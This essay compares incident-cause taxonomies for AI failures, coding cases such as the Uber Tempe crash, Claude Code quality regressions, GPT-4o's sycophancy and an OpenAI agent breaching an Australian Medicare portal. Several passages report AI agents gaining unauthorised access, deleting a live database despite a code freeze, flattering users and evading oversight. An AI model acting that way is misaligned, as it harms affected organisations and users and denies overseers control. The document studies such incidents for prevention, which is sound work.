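Raji and Dobbe use the Tempe crash in a broader argument against the way alignment researchers describe accidents. They take three problems from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list, find a real case to fit each, and compare the list's description of the problem with what went wrong.

The paper's examples for safe exploration, the problem of learning without doing damage, are the Uber crash in Tempe and a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Both companies were improving their software with data from public roads, so failures were to be expected, and safety depended on whether the safeguards worked. In Williston, the driver could have overridden the system at any moment. Researchers call this property safe interruptibility and try to build it into AI systems, but it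 did not help a driver who had come to rely on the automation and wasn't ready to intervene.

Their example of negative side effects is a lawsuit about Netflix's release of customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations. They argue that the harm came from a company's decision about whose interests mattered, rather than from anything a software agent did. Their example of scalable oversight is IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented IBM from training it on patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles and adapted poorly when treatment changed.

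Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that researchers neglect errors in engineering practice, such as those made during integration, validation and maintenance. They also think researchers pay too much attention to what designers intended and too little to institutions and the people a system affects.

These conclusions go further than the evidence. Raji and Dobbe examined three of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and did not test specification, robustness and assurance as a set. They also picked their own cases, which can show that organisational causes are sometimes decisive but not how often. Only the two car crashes had an accident investigation. The hospital ended the Watson project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, so that case is more an example of wasted money than of an accident. A much larger sample is needed to support their remark that reported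 causes are "hardly ever" technical malfunctions.

A defender of the three categories can also reply that assurance, read broadly, already includes oversight by people. The 2016 list had no assurance category, so part of the criticism applies to that list but not to the later scheme. On that reading, Arnold and Toner's inattentive dispatchers are an assurance failure, and many of the cases that Hoffmann codes as failed human oversight would be too. The NTSB similarly divides safety management into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, and discusses Uber's weak oversight of operators under "safety assurance", which it defines as continually examining whether existing controls work and looking for new risks.

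That reply works for oversight but not for engineering practice. Uber's engineers switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because two radar systems interfered with each other. This was an integration problem, which doesn't clearly fit under specification, robustness or assurance. This case supports Raji and Dobbe's point about engineering better than most of their own examples do.

A broad assurance label can also lead analysts to blame the wrong person. Kroll and colleagues call the Tempe operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide, a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. They argue that people are generally poor backups for automation, because someone who isn't actively in control becomes complacent and loses track of the situation. If so, "assurance failure: the operator was not watching" is accurate but misleading, since Uber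 had given the operator a job that people do badly.

### A framework for AI agents

HFACS has little on software, and the alignment categories have little on the setting in which software operates. Ezell and colleagues try to cover both in their 2025 framework for AI agents, which has three groups of causes loosely modelled on the chains of causes used to analyse human error.

| Group | What it includes | Example |
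|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | In May 2025, a changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to raise an alleged genocide in unrelated conversations |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A support agent gives generic advice because a usage limit blocks its access to a customer's orders |
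| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action | A coding agent overlooks existing code and writes a duplicate |

System and contextual factors make a cognitive error possible, and the error is the last step before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use cognitive errors as hypotheses about where a task went wrong, without assuming that agents think like people. For example, suppose an agent is told to add card payments to a website. If it misses that subscriptions need recurring charges, an analyst would code a failure of understanding. If it accounts for recurring charges but leaves out error handling in the code, the analyst would code a failure in carrying out the action. The fix would probably be clearer instructions in the first case and better testing in the second.

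The framework is most useful for linking each group of causes to the evidence needed to establish it. For system factors, an investigator needs the system prompt, the software's logs and a record of what the developer changed between versions. For contextual factors, the investigator needs the user's prompts, any outside material the agent read, and details of its tools, including their permissions and errors. Cognitive errors are harder to establish. They require the agent's actions and written reasoning, and perhaps enough access to rerun the same version of the system.

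Ezell and colleagues divide this evidence into what a company should report immediately and what it should keep in case investigators ask. The initial report would include the exact model version, basic information about the tools and a redacted activity log. The company would keep the full logs, the change records and the means to reconstruct the incident. An investigator can use the framework as a checklist of documents before choosing a cause code.

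In the pharmacy case, the deleted line is a system factor, and the change record would show who removed it and when. The father's question is the context. If the chatbot failed to recognise that a child needed a different dose, its error was one of understanding, and an engineer could use that finding.

But the framework has no group for the unread dashboard or the lack of a rule about approving edits. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as an inspiration, but their three groups have no equivalent of its two upper levels, supervision and organisation. The groups describe the agent in much more detail than HFACS could, but they leave out the managers who decided how to use it. An analyst who wanted to cover both the agent and its managers would have to add those levels back.

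### Agreement, access and boundaries

Safety scientists have measured how consistently people apply HFACS, which nobody seems to have done for CSET's causal field. The results are mixed. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) found it reliable in a study of 125 safety professionals. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, co-authored both studies, which are some of the strongest evidence for it.

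The first of these was also a fairly easy test. Ergai and colleagues recruited participants from HFACS training workshops and gave them 95 causes already extracted from accident reports, five for each of the 19 categories. An analyst facing a new incident must first decide what the causes are, and two analysts could disagree about that before either assigns a code.

Tests closer to real work are less reassuring. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips asked 22 military officers to code one aviation incident from an interview with a person involved. The mean kappa was 0.75, which is good, but the officers agreed strongly about the factors that had *not* contributed. Such agreement can make the average over a long list of codes higher than agreement on the few that matter. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of military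 air traffic control, found low consensus on the specific categories among both controllers and human factors specialists, which raises doubts about whether small organisations can use the codes reliably.

A language model could apply the codes more consistently. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small model to classify aviation accidents. They had to generate artificial examples because some categories are much rarer than others in the records. Even a perfectly consistent model could code only what the investigator had written down, so it would have nothing to code at the supervision level if nobody had asked about supervision.

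This is a serious problem for anyone working from news reports. The Tempe operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and the streaming company's records showed a programme playing throughout the trip. An analyst with only the interview would have blamed the tablet's design. The explanations for the delayed braking and the missing second operator came from Uber itself. Pittaras and McGregor point out that aviation has a long history of mandatory reporting with analytical findings, but a database editor filling in the "why it made sense" column for an AI incident would mostly be guessing.

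Organisational codes can be vague even when investigators have full access. The NTSB cited Uber's neglect of its own drug-testing policy as evidence of a poor safety culture, although it ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash. The neglect is reasonable evidence of how Uber enforced its rules, but citing it this way also shows how much the term "safety culture" can cover. A company given only this label would know even less about what to change than one given "assurance". The board's more specific findings, such as the unreviewed video and the missing safety plan, are much more useful.

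Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP but ask whether it needs changes for systems whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than written procedures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a related method, which looks for hazards before an accident, and finds it helpful for a very simple AI system. The paper leaves open whether the method can cover every way of losing control of very advanced AI.

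Kroll and colleagues also warn that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst sets by choosing which controllers to include. A detailed diagram can tempt people to treat a system that passes the analysis as safe. In Tempe, for example, the central reservation beside the crash site had a decorative brick cross that looked like a footpath, next to signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The NTSB described the bricks but did not list road design among the causes. A CAST analyst who drew the control structure around Uber and its regulators would also have missed the city's road designers, however detailed the rest of the diagram was.

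## The same incidents coded under each scheme

Some companies publish both the cause of an incident and the changes they made afterwards. An analyst can code such an incident from the published cause, then check whether someone who knew only the assigned category could have guessed the changes. Four incidents suit this exercise. In two, Anthropic damaged its own coding tool, once by editing the system prompt and once by introducing a bug. In the other two, OpenAI trained a model that flattered its users, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal.

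These four hand-picked cases can illustrate how the schemes differ but can't show how often each scheme works. The two Anthropic cases are also production incidents that might never be recorded in the AIID, because they mostly wasted programmers' time and money.

The codes below use the strict sense of specification and robustness, with a note wherever a looser definition would change the result. The software codes are Chen and colleagues' root causes for cloud services, such as "configuration" and "code bug". The organisational factors come from the companies' accounts and from documents that became public later.

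### A line in a system prompt

On 16 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its answers in Claude Code, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting text between actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that this made the tool worse at programming.

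The invented pharmacy employee also shortened a chatbot's answers by editing its prompt, but nobody reviewed that edit. Anthropic had tested its new prompt line for several weeks and found no decline. While investigating users' complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

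Specification fits this case well, even in the strict sense, because Anthropic told the model to be brief and it became brief at the expense of good code. Assurance also fits under the ICLR workshop's definition, which includes checks before release, because those checks missed the problem. It doesn't fit under Arnold and Toner's definition, which covers only failures during operation, because Anthropic found and removed the fault within four days.

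The closest software code is "configuration". Someone who knew only that would look for a recent settings change and reverse it, as Anthropic did. If the code also named the system prompt, they could probably guess the main lasting change. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every edit to Claude Code's prompt, and has built tools that make the edits easier to review and audit.

"Specification" is a weaker clue because it points to retraining the model as much as to rewriting the prompt. Anthropic had used both to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, so an engineer with only that label would have had to check the training and the prompt.

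Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company has since told its developers to limit edits meant for one model to that model, a corrective action that would have been hard to guess from any of these codes.

The post gives little information about organisational factors. It shows that the first tests were too narrow, but not who approved the line or whether the launch date limited the time for testing.

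### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

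Before the launch, the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement, and it launched the update based on the user trial.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

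The training rewarded something slightly different from what OpenAI wanted. The specification category describes this cause, even in the strict sense, but none of Chen and colleagues' codes does.

The "specification" label is a poor guide to the corrective actions, though. OpenAI's post lists six planned improvements, all concerning approval, testing or communication, whereas the label alone would lead a reader to expect a change to the reward. OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even if the numbers looked good. It would also give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, add tests for sycophancy and announce even small updates. Its engineers presumably changed the training too, but the post doesn't list that.

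An analyst could easily guess most of the list OpenAI announced from the label "assurance", as long as assurance includes work done before release. Under Arnold and Toner's definition, the label wouldn't apply, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and could reverse it. An analyst who followed their brief would therefore code this incident as specification alone and miss nearly everything on the list.

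The best clue is the organisational fact that OpenAI overrode its own testers. Anyone who knew that could guess that the company would listen to them more in future. An analyst using CAST would also ask why the decision made sense at the time, and the answer is more or less in the post. The testers had only a vague feeling to report, while the user trial had produced figures.

Ezell and colleagues give this update as an example of a system factor, and they put the 2025 edit to Grok's prompt in the same group. Their subdivisions separate the system prompt from training and feedback data, so an engineer could use them to decide whether to delete a sentence from the prompt or bring back an old model, which the group name alone wouldn't settle.

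### A bug that made a model forgetful

Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it later. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker and cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to do this once per session, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up users' allowances faster than they expected.

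The bug got past several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. The company took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

None of the three categories fits in the strict sense, though assurance would cover the missed bug if it includes checks before release. An analyst could argue for robustness because Anthropic describes an idle session as a corner case, but a programmer creates one just by taking a long break, and the fault was in ordinary software rather than in how the model handled a strange input. CSET's looser definition of specification would fit, as it does for nearly every incident.

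"Code bug" is a much more useful label. It leads analysts directly to the repair and readily suggests better code review. Anthropic had its automated review tool re-examine the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not, so the company is now giving the tool access to more of its code.

Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. Wu's term "concealer" would suggest this measure, as "code bug" would not, because one of the two experiments was running only inside the company and helped to hide the fault from its engineers. The measure is only a partial answer because the other experiment hid the bug in most command-line sessions, where Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version.

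Before choosing any code, an analyst would have had to work out how many incidents there were. On 4 March, Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April after complaints. That change, the bug and the prompt edit had separate causes, needed separate repairs, and affected different users at different times. To customers they looked like one general decline, and a database editor working from the complaints would probably have recorded them as one incident with one set of labels.

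Anthropic had a similar incident the year before. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to one model in the worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models for several days. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), records separate mitigations for each cause.

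Engineers could have used the software codes to trace the faults to the router, the server settings and the compiler, but the alignment categories would not have separated them. At most, a broad assurance label would fit all three, since The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

### An agent that went beyond its task

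In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The company's statement, which Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes at length, explains that its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. This one had trouble finding the figure, and gained unauthorised access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. (Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system.)

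OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. The AI Incident Database lists the breach as Incident 1707. OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian public bodies that month, with less serious results.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and OpenAI then began reviewing old training and test runs. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, found that the company's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened. On 10 September the team emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after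 the email.

Assurance is the clearest code here under either definition because OpenAI neither saw nor stopped what its agent was doing. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), thought the slow detection was the main lesson.

The specification category probably also applies. According to Coker, a spokesperson said OpenAI had found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity", but that phrase doesn't establish the cause. An analyst would need to know how OpenAI scored the task. If the model earned credit only for producing the right figure, the training encouraged it to keep trying after it should have given up. If it also earned credit for reporting that the figure was unavailable, the cause must be something else.

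Software codes fit this case poorly because nothing had malfunctioned. "Configuration" could arguably apply, since OpenAI had given an agent without full safeguards live access to the internet, but the company seems to have done so deliberately.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now supplies its models with stored copies of web pages, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). They report that the company also believes its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following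 breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

Someone who knew only that the incident was coded "assurance" could have guessed the new monitoring and the power to stop a run. This is the alignment categories' best result in the four cases. The code "configuration" would have led them to the block on internet access, but only if it specified the setting.

Kwon also announced changes that don't follow from either code. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reports that OpenAI will now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them informed, and that it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The promise to notify people sooner improves the company's response to a breach. Late notice came after the harm and can't have contributed to it, so even a good list of causes would leave it out.

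An organisational account does cover it. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI held back because it wanted to give the government a full explanation. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon told the inquiry staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both reasons are believable, and a reader could easily guess the new rule from either one.

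A CAST analyst might widen the control structure further to include the agency's inbox and the lack of any law requiring OpenAI to report. The Australian government has taken a similarly wide view and plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

### Which codes lead to the corrective actions

The table sets the codes beside what the companies did. "Broad assurance" means assurance that includes checks before release.

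| Incident | Alignment category | Software code | Organisational factors | Immediate repair | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code prompt edit (April 2026) | Specification, broad assurance | Configuration | Tests for prompt edits were too narrow | Deleted the line | Broad tests for every prompt edit, easier auditing, limits on edits meant for one model |
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Specification, broad assurance | None | OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts | Changed the prompt, then restored the old model | Behaviour can block a launch, sycophancy tests, more weight for testers |
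| Claude Code memory bug (March 2026) | Broad assurance only | Code bug | Staff often used a different version from customers | Corrected the code | Code review with access to more code, more staff on the public version |
| Medicare breach (June 2026) | Assurance, probably specification | Configuration, arguably | No timely detection, notice treated as a technical matter | None at the time, because nobody noticed | No live internet access, monitoring that can stop a run, immediate notice |

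The alignment categories give a mixed result. Assurance leads to some of the lasting changes in every row, but in three rows it does so only under the broad definition. In those three, it offers little more than "check more carefully", with no indication of whether to test a prompt, a model's personality or a piece of software. It is more useful in the Medicare case because OpenAI wasn't watching the agent and couldn't stop it.

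The specification category explains the causes of two incidents well, and probably of a third. But apart from deleting one line from a prompt, hardly any of the announced changes address specification problems. This may be because a company can promise better tests within a week of an incident, while finding a better reward is a research problem.

The software codes are better at suggesting the immediate repair. They suggest one for the prompt edit and the memory bug, and would have done so for each of the three faults in 2025. They suggest no useful repair for GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the old model, but this doesn't count in favor of any scheme, because going back to the last working version is so common that people think of it without a code.

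The code "configuration" is also less informative than it looks in the table, because it covers both the prompt edit and the agent's internet access. Someone who saw only the code couldn't tell which setting to change.

The organisational column does best, since each of its entries leads to at least one lasting change, but much of its advantage comes from its detail rather than its focus on organisations. The comparison is unfair because its entries are short descriptions written with the companies' explanations to hand, while the other two columns contain labels from fixed lists. If the column used HFACS's top-level labels instead, the GPT-4o entry would be "organisational influences" or "unsafe supervision", and nobody could guess from either that OpenAI would let a model's personality block a launch.

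The codes in all three columns look more useful in hindsight, because it is easy to see how a code leads to a corrective action when the action is in the next cell. For a fairer test, a researcher could give only the codes to engineers who had not read about the incidents, ask them what they would change, and compare their answers with what the companies did.

Using the companies' choices as the answer key is also a problem because a company can choose badly or stop too soon. In the Medicare case, the "specification" label suggests training the model to give up and say so when it can't find a figure by permitted means. Pearlman, Xinhua and White do not report this change from the hearing. The measures they describe restrict or watch what an agent does, but would not make it less inclined to do the same thing wherever the restrictions were weaker. OpenAI may be working on this too, but an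 analyst who had written down "specification" would know to ask. For GPT-4o, the label directs attention to the reward, while the company's list is all about testing. In both cases the alignment categories can point an analyst to possible fixes that the software codes cannot, though this counts against them when the test is to guess what the company chose.

### What the companies' accounts may leave out

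All four sets of codes depend heavily on what the companies chose to explain, and organisational causes are the easiest to omit. Anthropic's post on Claude Code describes three technical changes in detail but includes very little about who approved them or what pressure those people were under. There may have been no organisational problems, or Anthropic may have preferred not to discuss them.

Companies' accounts can also change. In its 10 September email, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. The account Gibson published later that month lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An analyst who coded the breach from the email would have underestimated it.

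Bringing in outside investigators doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only what had happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report covered a longer period and revealed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. These failures were an important organisational cause, but they fell outside the dates the investigators had to examine, and the public knows about them because OpenAI disclosed them.

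A count of organisational factors across companies' own accounts of incidents would therefore depend on how candid each company was, as well as on what caused the incidents. OpenAI has such a factor recorded against it because it admitted overruling its testers before releasing GPT-4o. A less forthcoming company could have avoided that entry by not disclosing the decision.

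## Whether the categories help prevent recurrence

A company that has just had an incident usually knows what to repair, whatever cause code it records. The code is more useful to people who weren't involved, such as a team at another company or new staff at the same one years later, who could avoid the failure if they learned about it in time. McGregor set up the AIID for such people. A product manager planning a video service for children would look up earlier incidents, find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and add requirements for moderation. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find that a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking because a camera had detected her picture on the side of a bus, and would add similar images to the car's safety tests.

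Both of these people search by what a system does, and neither needs a failure category to find the incident. To help prevent recurrence, the categories would have to help them choose a remedy or lead them to incidents they would not have thought to look for.

### The case for the three categories

Each category suggests a set of remedies. After a specification failure, a team changes what it told or trained the system to do. After a robustness failure, the team tests and trains the system under more varied conditions. After an assurance failure, the team improves monitoring or makes the system easier to stop.

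A broad label can help engineers apply a lesson from one kind of product to another, and it works well in the case of the woman on the bus. "Robustness" leads fairly directly to McGregor's remedy, whether the product is a car, a delivery robot or a warehouse camera. "Face recognition error" would describe the original fault more precisely, but an engineer whose car doesn't recognise faces might skip an incident with that label.

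Broad categories also stay useful as the technology changes, whereas detailed findings about AI go out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and safety requirements, and that much of it will be stale by then. A finding that nobody was watching the agent would probably still be relevant after that delay, while a finding about one model's quirks may not be.

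Because alignment researchers use the same three words, a label can also connect an incident to research on its cause. This may matter most for specification. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorted the measures proposed in 13 documents and found that testing and auditing was the most common type, with 127 proposals, or 15 per cent, while model alignment was among the types mentioned much less often. Rarely mentioned measures can still be important. A company that worked only from such documents might seldom ask whether it had given its system the wrong objective, and using the label "specification" would at least prompt it to ask.

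### The case against them

Trout and colleagues criticise incident reports that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated", because the cause could be poisoned training data, an attacker's prompt or a flawed system prompt, and each needs different prevention. The three categories separate these causes somewhat better. An analyst would probably put the flawed system prompt under specification and the attacker's prompt under robustness, but the poisoned data could go under either.

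An analyst who knew the category still wouldn't know who had to act. "Specification failure" covers faults in both the system prompt and the model's training. A company that rents its model can rewrite the prompt but can't retrain the model. In a CSET study of six mechanisms of harm, Hoffmann similarly warns against a single approach to prevention because so many different people are involved.

A category can suggest a remedy that the organization using it can't carry out. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes several American lawyers who filed documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The penalties ranged from a $1,000 donation plus costs in Utah to a $31,000 fine for a California firm. Under CSET's broad definition these are specification failures, and the matching remedy is to change the model so that it invents less. A law firm can't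 do that, but it can have somebody look up every case before filing, which is closer to assurance. Whether the label helps the firm therefore depends on which category the analyst chooses, and the definitions don't settle that.

Critics also object that the categories favour changes to the model over changes to how people use it. McGregor's own example of the mistranslated "good morning" supports this objection. In it, a risk officer at a social network learns that no technical fix could rule out such a mistake, and that it would be sensible to mark the text clearly as a machine translation. Few people who read "robustness failure" would think of adding such a notice. Raji and Dobbe make a similar complaint about alignment research as a whole.

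The objection that the labels lead analysts to focus on the model is plausible, but it rests on examples, and there are counterexamples. OpenAI's flattering model was a clear specification failure, yet nearly all the improvements the company announced were to testing and approval. Assurance is also mostly about what people do around a model. To test the objection, someone would have to give analysts the same incident with and without the labels.

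### Four steps from a code to a prevented incident

A code can prevent a repeat elsewhere only if somebody records it and a later team finds it, recognises its own system in the record, and acts. Losses at each step multiply, so if each of the four steps worked half the time, only one code in 16 would prevent a repeat.

The first step often fails for legal reasons. Trout and colleagues report that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. They base this on cyber insurance and expect the same of AI. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The causes that go unrecorded are probably not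 a random sample, because a company has most reason to keep quiet when it ignored a warning.

Records that cover only harmful incidents also leave out most of what analysts could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a scheme limited to serious harm would exclude nearly all earlier occurrences of the same fault.

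A later team then has to find the incident record. According to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies in the United States have at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine. AI incident data could also become hard to combine, since China, the EU, California and South Korea had each adopted their own reporting mandates by November 2025.

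Even within one database, the three categories are a poor way to search. When McGregor searched an early version of the AIID for "translate", it returned 40 reports. Someone who filtered for robustness instead would also have to read about security robots and chatbots. They would still miss most of the relevant incidents, because CSET's students applied the categories to only about 6 per cent of the current database.

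It is easier to help a team find a report of a relevant incident than to get the team to see that it applies to their own system. For example, engineers at a bank whose AI agent reconciles accounts might read that a coding agent deleted a company's database and see nothing in common with their own product. The category "assurance failure" is general enough to include the bank's agent, but so general that the engineers could reply that they already have monitoring. They would find it harder to dismiss a description such as "the agent could delete live data without approval for each command", because they could check whether it was true of their own agent.

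The last step can fail even when the others succeed. Newspapers have covered invented citations widely, and any lawyer who uses a chatbot can see that the same thing could happen to them. Yet Atherton's list of incidents added to the AIID in mid-2026 still includes many such cases. Checking citations takes time, and a lawyer close to a deadline may skip it. One court in Texas made a lawyer take a course on generative AI, but safety specialists generally consider training a weak corrective action because it works only as long as people remember and follow it. Filing software that rejected any citation it couldn't find in a legal database would be stronger, but a lawyer's employer or a court would have to pay for it, and analysts can't determine which from a cause code.

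Publicity may have prevented some incidents despite these repeats. The AIID has no record of the lawyers who read about the fines and started checking. Many more lawyers also use chatbots now, so incidents could rise even if the rate among lawyers who use them fell.

### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues tried to count the responses. They combined 9,705 news articles from the OECD's incident monitor, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the actions that each article described. It found actions in 6,893 articles, or 71 per cent.

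The researchers started with the taxonomy from *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, which has 23 types of measure in four groups: governance, technical, operational and transparency controls. They found that many real responses fitted none of these types, so they added nine more. These include switching off a feature, restricting where people can use a system, lawsuits, regulatory penalties, compensation and denying responsibility. GPT-5-mini then gave each article up to five labels from the full list of 32.

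It assigned 23,994 labels, about 3.5 per article. Of these, 14,365 (60 per cent) belong to the original types and 9,629 (40 per cent) to the new ones. These totals put a ceiling on each kind of response:

| Kind of response | Largest possible share of labels | What else the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and restrictive, together | 40% | Compensation, market restrictions, training, investigations and denials |
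| Technical controls, apart from switching off features | 60% | Governance, testing, monitoring and disclosure |

The true shares must be lower than these ceilings, because each total includes other responses. The researchers also describe the new labels as a 67 per cent expansion, which is the ratio of new labels to old ones (9,629 / 14,365) and does not measure how well the responses worked.

Legal and restrictive responses matter here because an organisation can make them without knowing what caused the incident. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost it $482 in refunds, plus legal expenses. Suspending the chatbot prevents it from repeating the mistake, whatever the cause, but doesn't show other airlines how to run their own chatbots safely.

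Some of the other responses would not prevent a recurrence. GPT-5-mini extracted three responses from one article about YouTube Kids: an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and the use of machine learning to pick out the most harmful videos for review. Only the last is likely to catch a new video from a new channel.

The study counts articles, so a famous incident can be counted many times, and the three collections probably overlap. The researchers checked 300 classified articles by hand and found that the distribution of labels changed by only 1 to 3 per cent when they reworded the prompt. This shows that the software was consistent, but not that it was accurate.

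Despite its title, the paper also doesn't establish which responses work. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what news reports said organisations had done, but did not check whether the incidents recurred. They describe the taxonomy as mainly descriptive and leave matching risks to remedies in working systems to future research.

### A registry with fields for mechanisms

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to preventing repeats. Its 487 records cover events involving AI agents and some other autonomous systems. The researchers selected these records from 602 candidates after merging duplicates. Each record must have entries for six kinds of information, with anything the sources don't establish marked as missing.

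The table shows the six fields filled in for a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database. The entries paraphrase the researchers' account.

| Required field | What it records | The Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent role | Whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output that a person acted on | The agent acted |
| Autonomy | How independently it acted in the event | Semi-autonomous: a user set the task but didn't approve each command |
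| Tool capability | What the agent could do | It could change a live database |
| Initial vector | What set off the event | Apparently no attacker |
| Guardrail outcome | Whether a safeguard held | It went ahead despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions |
| Source evidence | A link and a supporting quotation | A public report |

The engineers at the imaginary bank could compare each row with their own agent. They might find that their agent can also change live data and that a written instruction is the only safeguard. The obvious fixes would be to remove that permission or require approval for each deletion. An analyst could reasonably apply any of the three alignment categories to the Replit case, but the bank couldn't use the label until the analyst added most of these details.

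Kumar and colleagues also show how a record can lead to a new test. In InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 tests for agents, an attacker always hides an instruction in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for those. The gap is the same kind as in McGregor's story about the woman on the bus, but on a larger scale. Finding it requires a field that records what set off each event, which the three categories don't provide.

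The registry has little information about which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, or 80 per cent, public sources contain no information on how controls performed. Organisations also seldom report controls that worked, so even complete data on how controls performed would mainly show failures. Kumar and colleagues accept that their registry can't measure how often agents fail or whether any control is effective.

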